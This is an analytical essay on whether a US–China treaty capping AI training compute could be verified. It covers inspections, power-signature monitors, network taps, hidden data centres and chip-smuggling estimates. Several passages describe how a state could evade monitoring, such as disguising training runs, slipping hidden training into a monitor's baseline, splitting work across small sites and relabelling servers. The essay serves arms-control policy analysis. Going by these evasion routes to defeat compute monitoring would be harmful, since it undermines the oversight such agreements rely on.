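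Inspectors can count chips, as they can missiles, and whether a chip breaks the rules may depend on what its owner does with it, as it did with the 9M729 missile. But the INF Treaty could ban missiles entirely because neither country's economy needed them, and no government will agree to have no AI chips. Some nuclear agreements also relied on the two sides being roughly equal, and Daley warns that this may not be true of AI. A country that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to tell its rival what it is doing.

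Daley also argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Restricted access already leads to doubt and then to demands for more intrusive checks. AI can worsen this cycle because a monitor can use it to infer more from harmless-looking data, such as a laboratory's schedule from its power use. As a partial remedy, he proposes designing monitoring to reveal compliance and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected side check what the monitors have kept. He concedes that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state.

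The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment suggests that the cycle can be avoided, at least when both leaders want a deal. Daley proposes that technical experts begin testing monitoring methods before governments fix their positions, possibly through separate national exercises or unofficial ones. He cites an international group of seismologists that spent two decades preparing methods for the comprehensive test ban, and notes that AI is developing too fast to allow that much time. The Joint Verification Experiment is a quicker model, since its second explosion came only nine months after the agreement to hold the experiment. In an AI version, each country might measure a harmless training run of known size with its own preferred method, then compare the results and list what else the measurements revealed.

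Such an exercise would test the instruments but not how quickly a government responds. Daley points out that if a monitor discovers a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. The United States made its public accusation six years after the first reported test of the Russian missile, while a large training run can finish within months.

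## A limit on large training runs at declared data centres

In September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Donald Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed the idea of a deal with China to slow AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted AI with the Cold War, when in his view the United States could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

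Sacks does not seem to demand verification of every promise. In May he called talks with China worth exploring, though limited, and cited the 2024 statement on AI and nuclear weapons as an earlier success, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. Neither country can verify that statement, but Washington gave up almost nothing by making it. A limit on training AI would require each country to give up more, and a country that secretly broke it might gain a lead.

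Some people who want a deal agree with Sacks about the present. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded Gladstone AI, which assessed catastrophic AI risks for the US government, thinks a disaster may one day push Trump and Xi into an emergency slowdown. But he told the interviewer Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that today's technology could not confirm with confidence that China had stopped. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about the future in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses large numbers of AI chips, but expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

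A cap on the size of training runs (the computations that produce AI models from data) is a fairer test of Sacks's claim than a promise to "keep AI under human control", because a cap at least gives verifiers a number to check.

### The draft agreement

The most detailed public text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. They acknowledge that neither government has the will to sign it. The treaty is still a useful test case, even for readers who do not share their fears, because it spells out what monitors would do.

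The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform.

| Size of the run | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | About a week's work for 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring | |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ |
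| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned | |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and because training methods may become more efficient.

To enforce the limit, each country would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared site, a data centre that it has reported and opened to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of them would take about 28 hours. Because a declared site of that size could be used to break the treaty so quickly, inspectors would need to know more than where the chips are.

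For a run between the two thresholds, a developer would have to report all its code and training data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could examine the data under supervision but not take any away. A technical body serving the coalition could ask for copies of the model during and after training.

This is a lot to ask, especially of Anthropic and OpenAI, which already restrict access to their models in China, according to the Associated Press. The low limit helps a little, since a permitted run would involve less valuable secrets than a frontier run. But the same buildings might hold the most advanced models from before the treaty, which companies could keep using. The draft is also unclear about who would see a model once the technical body had a copy. One article requires the body to pass everything it receives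 to Washington and Beijing, but under another, countries will not gain access to models they did not train.

### Following one declared site

Suppose a Chinese company has a data centre with chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s. It tells the monitors that the chips only answer questions from chatbot users. Running a finished model this way is called inference, and the treaty allows it.

China would have 120 days to register the site, listing the type, number and serial numbers of its chips and how they connect to each other. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors confirmed their destruction.

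Inspectors do not need to check every chip. If 100 of the 10,000 were missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Between visits, cameras and seals could show whether anyone had removed chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. It also checks buildings for hidden rooms during construction, which would be just as useful at a data centre.

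The register shows that the chips are present but not what they are being used for. Several methods could help determine their use, but each would reveal some secret information.

| Method | Claim it checks | What it could expose | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | The registered chips are in place | The site's layout, suppliers and staff | Routine at nuclear sites |
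| Slow links between groups of chips | The chips cannot easily join in one large training run | The layout of the network | Simple equipment, but it may not stop newer training methods |
| Network taps | Traffic matches the company's records | Little at first, but later checks need the original data | Detailed designs, with the strongest versions still unbuilt |
| Rerunning a sample | The declared code and data produced the declared results | Models, code and users' data, unless a secure facility contains them | Works in part, but exact repetition is difficult |
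| Power measurement | The chips' activity fits the declared work | When the company is busy and when its work changes | Laboratory tests on individual chips |
| On-chip security | The chip ran the software that it recorded | Potentially little, but a flaw could expose everything on the chip | On sale, but not secure against a hostile state |

With the training methods of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. An agreement could therefore limit training by requiring **slow links** between groups of chips. If low-capacity cables connected the groups at the Chinese site, each group could still answer users' questions, but together they would struggle to train a large model. This method is attractive to rivals because it needs little access to the company's data. But developers are getting better at training across scattered groups of chips. The draft bans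 research into this kind of training, so the monitors would have to verify that ban as well.

**Network taps** copy or record data as it passes along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting them on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap would turn each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents. Foreign monitors would receive only the hashes. They could later pick some at random and require the company to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers would check it without showing it to the monitors.

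If a fraction *p* of the records is false, a random sample of *k* records has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of including at least one false record. With 3,200 checks, monitors would have a 96% chance of catching a company that had falsified one record in 1,000. If it had falsified only one in 10,000, the chance would fall to about 27%.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other has built. A passive splitter sends the company a copy of everything that goes to the monitors, so the company can see that only hashes are leaving. Taps at the edge of a data centre make it harder to take the finished model out, but they do not directly detect training inside. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case an operator of a very large site could still smuggle out a model within days by hiding it in ordinary output. The researchers expect a small team to need a few months to build a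 demonstration device. Taps between individual chips would reveal more about training, but the most complete versions would require redesigned hardware.

**Rerunning a sample** tests whether the company's records are true. Monitors might choose a few minutes of declared work, load the same model and inputs onto other chips, and compare the results. Tiny rounding differences can make the same computation produce slightly different answers, and a cheater can exploit any tolerance the monitors allow. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a large model's computations repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed, according to Cankaya and colleagues. Securing the facility where the reruns happen may be harder, because the monitors must be sure that nobody has tampered with its computers and the company must be sure that its model cannot be copied out of it.

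**On-chip security** would avoid much of this guesswork by having each chip sign a log of what it ran. Some versions of the necessary features are already common, but their security record is poor. Baker and colleagues note that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such features from Intel and AMD in 2024 alone. The United States and China would also each have to rely on chips whose designers or manufacturers they may not trust. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues think secure versions would probably take another two to five years to develop.

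The draft allows lighter inspection of sites that matter to national security, with more automated checks and less access for foreigners. Armies and intelligence agencies would insist on something like this, but a government could misuse the exception by declaring a site sensitive and moving forbidden work there.

Sacks's claim is too sweeping. Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site today, and several methods could make a large forbidden run there slower or riskier. But he is right that none of these methods could yet give either government strong assurance against a determined effort by the other to cheat.

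### Listening to one chip

Power measurement has some of the best recent test results. A chip draws current in different patterns when it trains a model, runs a trained one or sits idle, and a sensor outside the chip can record those patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether these patterns could expose training that an operator was trying to hide.

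Kimpson clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Amodo Design, which provides chips fitted with sensors for security research, hosted the equipment. Some recordings captured permitted activity (inference and idling). Others captured training that was either undisguised or disguised in one of five ways, such as by alternating it with inference.

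A program then learned what the permitted work looked like. It scored the current in five-second windows, giving higher scores to less familiar patterns, and flagged any window whose score passed a threshold. The monitor raised an alarm when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows. The program learned without any examples of training runs, so inspectors would not have to guess every disguise in advance.

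The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training. In a separate day of recordings, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, usually within about three seconds. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are strong results for a small experiment. The model had 168 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, whereas leading models have many billions. Kimpson also tested only one chip, and a large training run uses thousands. The disguises did not adapt to the monitor, but a government with months to practise would adapt its own. The margin for error was also small, because the best-disguised run scored as low as 0.658 against a threshold of 0.629.

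Earlier experiments show why adapting matters. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp trained a program on labelled examples of different kinds of work, and it recognised training with 97% accuracy on types of model it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip. When the researchers tried disguises that their programs had not learned, detection fell as low as 48% for Gargiulo and Kulp and 43% for Rahman and Tajdari. Measuring accuracy only on honest operators would have missed this weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98% with an additional test.

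Kimpson's method depends heavily on its baseline, the recordings of permitted work that the program compares against. If inspectors accidentally leave out a type of permitted work, the alarm may sound almost constantly whenever the chip does that work. In one test where the baseline had no recordings of idling, the alarm sounded for 99.97% of the idle time. This makes the monitor useless, but everyone can tell that something is wrong.

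Hidden training in the baseline is more dangerous. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor stopped detecting the best-disguised run altogether. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so it would have seemed to an inspector to be working normally.

Inspectors could test for this by running their own training and checking that the monitor flags it. The test must resemble the disguised training they suspect, because the corrupted monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. They would also have to supervise the baseline recordings on several days, because when Kimpson used a few minutes from a single session as the baseline, the program wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

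Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they compare a warhead with a reference. If the reference is fake, the comparison is worthless. But a warhead's function stays the same, while a busy data centre may run hundreds of models and update them often, and each new kind of work could need another reference recording.

### 27,000 alarms a day

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds tolerable, and for one chip it is. The Chinese site has 10,000. If each had its own monitor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would face

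10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 27,000 alarms a day.

If an inspector spent five minutes on each false alarm, the site would need more than 280 inspectors working eight-hour shifts every day just to handle them.

The true number could be very different, because the estimate rests on a single false alarm. If false alarms occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for this site runs from about 700 to 150,000 a day. Kimpson's one false alarm also came while the chip was idle. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but the test included less than half an hour of it, so the result is statistically compatible with as many as 6.3 an hour. At that rate, a busy site would produce about 1.5 million false alarms a day.

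Pooling the signals could help inspectors distinguish a training run from false alarms. A large run needs many chips at once, whereas random false alarms should be scattered across the site. Suppose inspectors divide the 10,000 chips into 20 groups of 500. With 27,000 false alarms a day across the site, each group would produce about one a minute. If inspectors responded only when at least 10 chips in a group raised an alarm in the same minute, false alarms alone would trigger a response about once every 17 months. A training run using all 500 chips in a group should trigger one almost immediately.

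That calculation assumes that false alarms on different chips are independent, but a software update or a cooling fault could disturb thousands of chips at once. An operator might also spread forbidden training thinly to keep each group of chips below the limit, which would slow the work, but perhaps not enough. Nobody can say how well pooling would work until someone tests it on large groups of chips, including a group whose operator is trying to cheat.

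Pooling is different from fitting fewer sensors. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper than one for each chip, but the measurements would be less precise. If errors let the company hide 5% of the site's work, it could use the equivalent of 500 chips to pass the treaty's limit in about 23 days.

Follow-up checks could remove more false alarms. A computer could compare each alarm with the company's maintenance records. Inspectors could rerun the work declared for the time of the alarm, and interview staff if the results did not match. A lie might be hard to maintain across a large team (OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4), though Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people who need to know about it.

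If maintenance records explained 99% of the 27,000 daily false alarms and reruns explained 90% of the rest, inspectors would have 27 cases a day to investigate in person. But each check might also dismiss some real violations. If each correctly kept 95% of them, about 90% would reach an inspector. The company also controls the maintenance records, so it could invent an entry to explain a suspicious alarm.

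### From an alarm to a finding

Even a well-supported alarm would not prove that anyone had broken the treaty. Kimpson's monitor shows that a chip is doing something unfamiliar, not that it is training a model. When the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must investigate but which may have a legitimate explanation.

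Now suppose the Chinese company does start a forbidden run, using all 10,000 chips. The monitors raise thousands of alarms within seconds. Washington complains to Beijing, which under the draft has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The run passes the limit after 28 hours, before Beijing has to acknowledge the complaint.

The draft does contain a faster remedy, which requires the operator to switch off a site's chips if the technical body cannot tell whether the site is complying. But the United States and China can each veto the body's decisions, so Beijing could keep the site running. It could also block a formal finding of a treaty violation, because the council that makes those findings would initially consist of the two governments and act only by consensus.

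Washington could still act alone. The draft lets a country respond to credible evidence of a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military attack. Fred Iklé's question applies here, because for the threat of attack to deter it, China would have to believe that an American president would risk war over evidence from electric currents. Smaller penalties agreed in advance, such as an automatic suspension of chip sales, might be more believable.

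An American government that wanted the treaty to look successful could take the easier option of treating real alarms as noise, since so many others would be false. Officials could raise the alarm threshold to save inspectors' time, accept "software maintenance" as an explanation without asking for a rerun, or leave awkward cases open until after the next summit. At 27,000 alarms a day, they could truthfully announce after a year that inspectors had reviewed almost 10 million alarms and confirmed no violations, even if the company had trained a forbidden model.

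Opponents of the treaty could misuse the same figure by calling it 10 million signs of Chinese cheating. They could easily point to a few unexplained alarms, since any system this large would have some.

The two governments could make both tricks harder by deciding in advance which patterns of alarms require a rerun and recording why inspectors closed each case. The draft already requires the technical body to give both governments all its monitoring data, unfiltered. An American intelligence agency or a congressional committee could therefore re-examine cases that the White House had dismissed, if the White House let it see the data.

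Planted tests would check the analysts who review alarms as well as the sensors. Each year, inspectors might arrange 40 short, disguised training runs at declared sites, with the host government's permission but without telling the analysts. If the analysts referred 38 of them for investigation, a report of no violations would be reassuring. If they referred only 12, a real violation of the same kind would have only about a 30% chance of being referred. The people running the tests should not answer to the officials who negotiated the treaty, because those officials would have a reason to make the tests easy.

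## Undeclared chips and hidden data centres

A government could break a limit on training at an undeclared data centre, even if inspectors could prove that every declared one obeyed it. It could then truthfully announce that every site the inspectors visited had passed. Scher and colleagues count hidden sites among the significant challenges for their draft treaty, because each side needs good grounds to believe that the other is not running a secret project on undeclared chips.

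In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement of such an agreement into three tasks: preventing misuse of chips already being monitored, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task and found that monitored chips had received the most attention. But they think the search for hidden chips will fail first as violations require less computing.

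A monitored chip stays monitored however low the limit goes, and if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing, they can have its power cut. New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A secret chip factory would be bigger and easier to find than a secret data centre. Inspectors have no list of hidden data centres to work from, and smaller ones are harder to pick out because they resemble a larger number of ordinary buildings.

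Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the US and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. China also makes some AI chips domestically. If tracking did work, monitors would only have to find chips that existed before the agreement began. A government that expected a treaty would therefore do best to hide some chips before signing.

### Counting the world's chips

The best public count of AI chips is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which combines chipmakers' sales figures with estimates of who bought what. Its figures are in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does the work of two H100s counts twice. Koopmanschap and Barten start from its worldwide total of 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to named companies. It attributed about 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to Chinese customers as a group and about 3.36 million to everyone else.

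Chips can be untraced without being hidden. Epoch AI thinks that dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia chips it cannot assign to an owner, and that many others belong to national AI projects in countries such as France and Canada. Some may still be with a server assembler. The Chinese figure covers sales to Chinese companies and doesn't imply that the Chinese government owns the chips or that anyone is hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

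A chip with a known owner can also be hidden, because Epoch tracks who owns chips, not where they are. The large data centres it has catalogued house only 15% of the total. An analyst may know that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s without knowing where a given thousand of them are.

Even the manufacturer can lose track of its chips. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 of its chips, and could not find about 50,000 of them, more than a third of the reported total. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*), but it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

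The totals are uncertain too. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in how it treated Oracle's chips that had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents.

### What a searcher can see

Cooling equipment is the best clue to a hidden data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s turns about 10 megawatts of electricity into heat, and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have a cooling tower, so the site stands out. But a site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of air-cooled units found at hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

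Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts but may fail below that. The figure comes from one small test of a program that picks out data centres in images. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody in the test was trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that did try might conceal 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, though 100,000 would be difficult.

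Electricity records could reveal a building that draws steady power day and night, as a data centre does, but cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines do too. The power company that supplies the records may also answer to the government that is cheating.

Informants can explain what a building is for, as defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme did. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but of uncertain value, because their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small site needs fewer people, so it has fewer potential informants.

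If satellites had a 30% chance of finding a site, power records 20% and informants 40%, at least one would find it about 66% of the time. That assumes the methods fail independently. But a government that put its chips in an old mine, with a private generator and vetted staff, could defeat all three at once.

False leads are also a problem. Suppose 2,000 buildings in a country look as if they could hold 1,000 chips, but only one does. A screening method has an 80% chance of flagging that building, but it also flags 5% of the others, or about 100 buildings. If inspectors are allowed to visit ten flagged buildings a year, they have about an 8% chance of reaching the right one in the first year. The test-ban negotiators of 1963 had much the same problem with unexplained earthquakes.

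Hidden sites may be easiest to find during construction. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Power and cooling look manageable, and satellites would rarely detect the heat. But perhaps only 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables, and commercial ships carry transponders that report their positions. Repairs would also be a serious problem. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating government would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

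### What 1,000 chips can do

Whether these blind spots matter depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. A cluster of 1,000 then performs 4 × 10¹⁷ a second and reaches the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The servers would draw about 1.3 megawatts, far below the level at which satellites can reliably detect them. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the same cluster would need about eight years to reach it, and its owner would surely have bought better chips by then.

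The table shows how many H100s a cheater would need to reach each limit within a year.

| Training limit | Time for 1,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year | Power for the servers | Could satellites find one such site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 80 | 0.1 MW | Almost certainly not |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.5 months | 800 | 1 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 8,000 | 10 MW | Borderline |
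| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 80,000 | 100 MW | Probably, unless well hidden |

Four proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would ban training above a set amount of compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one other proposal set it at 10²⁵ and two set it at 10²⁷. A rival could verify compliance with the highest limit largely by satellite, but that limit would allow models far bigger than the ones that worry Scher and colleagues. Enforcing the lowest limit would require accounting for nearly every cluster of 80 chips in the world.

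A cheater can also divide the work. Eight sites with 1,000 H100s each could together reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a year, if they could train one model without losing much speed to the slow connections between them. Each site would look like an ordinary commercial building. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for data centres.

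### A limit that has to keep falling

Koopmanschap and Barten expect more efficient training methods to force the limit down over time, but they do not estimate how fast.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year. After four years it would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Finishing within a year would then take about 100 H100s instead of 8,000, and a project that satellites might have found would fit in a shipping container. If the requirement only halved each year, a cheater would still need just 500 or so chips after four years. Both rates are invented, but at either one, violations that were detectable when the agreement began would stop being detectable within a few years.

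Negotiators could keep the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, which would leave violations fairly visible, but the limit would no longer cover every dangerous model. They could instead lower it, but then they would lose the ability to check compliance from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying ways to slow the decline in the compute needed to train dangerous models, such as bans on some research.

Newer chips make the problem worse by fitting more computing into each megawatt. Epoch's figures imply about 680 H100s per megawatt of computing equipment, compared with 864 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's newer site in Abilene, Texas.

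### Smuggling as evidence

Smuggling despite American export controls gives some evidence of how many chips can move without outsiders noticing. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's.

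Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting that total for doubtful allegations and undetected cases gave a central estimate of 530,000. The second method, multiplying the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, gave a central estimate of 700,000.

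The weakest input to Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's central assumption is 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. If known cases brought 200,000 H100-equivalents into China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 2 million.

Other estimates overlap with Epoch's. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis published a higher figure in November 2026, according to *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* (Tom's Hardware).

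| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | "Recent years" | Over 1.5 gigawatts, perhaps 1.5 million chips | Not given |

The agreement among the first three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk and Epoch both built on the CNAS model. The conversion of 1.5 gigawatts into chips is also uncertain. If SemiAnalysis was counting the power of whole servers and networks, the same figure would mean about 720,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz attributes to Epoch an estimate of about two million chips, which is above the top of Epoch's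 April range.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a separate indication of smuggling in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Most of the $3.2 billion difference could be smuggled AI servers, though the totals alone don't show what was shipped.

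### What the prosecutions show

In the largest American case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others. An intermediary had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of 2025. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing the two figures. A report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants tougher controls, describes the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. The larger figure may prove closer to the truth, since the indictment alleges that most of the intermediary's servers went to China, but prosecutors have put a specific value on only part of the alleged diversion.

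Prosecutors say the defendants moved identification labels onto dummy servers to fool auditors. The same trick could fool a treaty inspector who only read serial numbers, so inspectors would have to run a test on the chips in at least some checks.

In December 2025, US authorities announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, which warehouse workers allegedly relabelled with a made-up brand name and classified as "adapters". One defendant pleaded guilty. In October 2026, prosecutors announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer in a case involving more than $300 million of servers. Taiwan has charged nine people in a case involving 130 newer servers, 74 of which reached China. Many defendants in these cases have not been convicted.

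Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and said that diverted products in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent. But court cases include only what investigators have found, and a seller has an interest in a low number. Governments can also be slow to act. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* mentions reports that the US Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. It blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, about a year after Nvidia's audit.

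### Checking where a chip is

A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. The weak point is the secret key that the chip uses to identify itself, because anyone who extracts it can have another machine answer from the approved location.

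American rules have relied mainly on paperwork and visits. Since January 2026, licences to sell Nvidia's H200 in China have required customer screening and controls on remote access. In spring 2026, the House committee was still urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to include a way to detect diversion. Nvidia has been working on a location tool but had not released it when Tom's Hardware reported on the China Telecom chips. To check on chipmaking equipment in China, American officials need Chinese permission, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort them during visits.

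Outsiders can sometimes detect chips without being able to locate them. The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 banned Nvidia chips in China Telecom's network through monitoring software but could not say where they were. According to Fernholz, the researcher Will DePue found traces of banned Blackwell chips in the published weights of leading Chinese models, but those chips might have been in an overseas data centre that a Chinese company was legally renting. DePue's method also requires a copy of the model, which a government that had broken a treaty would be very unlikely to publish.

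### Why a treaty would be different

China never agreed to the American export ban, and selling the banned chips inside China is not illegal. Dealers have advertised them on online marketplaces, which let reporters count the sellers. Chinese customs officers apparently recorded many of the servers from Malaysia without worrying that the figures might look bad.

If Beijing meant to keep a treaty, it could close those marketplaces and order companies to declare their chips, so the smuggling figures probably overstate how many chips would stay hidden. If it meant to cheat, it would hide its chips better than private dealers do, because there would be no advertisements to count and the security services could help. Smuggling is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not check China's first declaration very closely, though it is poor evidence of whether China would keep a treaty.

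Suppose Beijing declared the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch attributes to Chinese customers and another 290,000 smuggled ones, which would match the bottom of Epoch's range. If Epoch's central estimate is right, the declaration would omit 370,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days. An error of 1,000 chips would be far too small to notice.

Some companies might hide chips even if Beijing wanted an honest count, because declaring smuggled chips could expose their suppliers to American prosecution. Washington could reduce that risk by offering an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, though it would have to forgive crimes it is now prosecuting.

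A US–China treaty might also miss chips in a third country. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through a cloud provider. Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out such rentals, and the American chip rule of November 2026 restricts them. An agreement on training would have to specify whether the owner, the user or the host country must declare the chips.

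### American capacity that Beijing could not see

Undeclared chips would be a bigger problem for China than for the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, while Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. If Google left 1% of its computing power off a declaration, the undeclared chips would equal about 50,000 H100s and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. With 1% of all Chinese companies' computing power, the same amount of computation would take more than eight months.

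Beijing would have some advantages in searching for hidden American data centres. American companies publish accounts, apply for building permits and talk to reporters, and Epoch used records like these to build its catalogue of data centres. But American intelligence agencies and armed forces also have secret computing facilities, some of which commercial cloud companies run for them. Epoch's methodology does not list the US government as a separate owner, and it assigns rented chips to the cloud company. If Amazon ran chips for an intelligence agency, they would probably appear under Amazon's name, with their purpose unknown.

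Washington is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into classified sites. It could instead offer to cap the sites' power supply, which inspectors might measure from outside the fence. At the density of the Abilene site, one megawatt of computing equipment would support about 860 H100-equivalents. A site that size would need more than nine years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a one-megawatt cap would be reassuring if the limit were set there. But the draft treaty's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, which the site could reach in 34 days, so the cap would be nearly useless. It would also do nothing about classified sites that Washington had not disclosed.

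Both governments might prefer not to search thoroughly for undeclared sites. If American officials demanded access to a suspicious building in China, Chinese officials could ask to see a classified one in the United States. Each government could avoid such inspections by accepting the other's declaration, and both could then report that all known sites complied.

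## Shared model tests and limits on automated AI research

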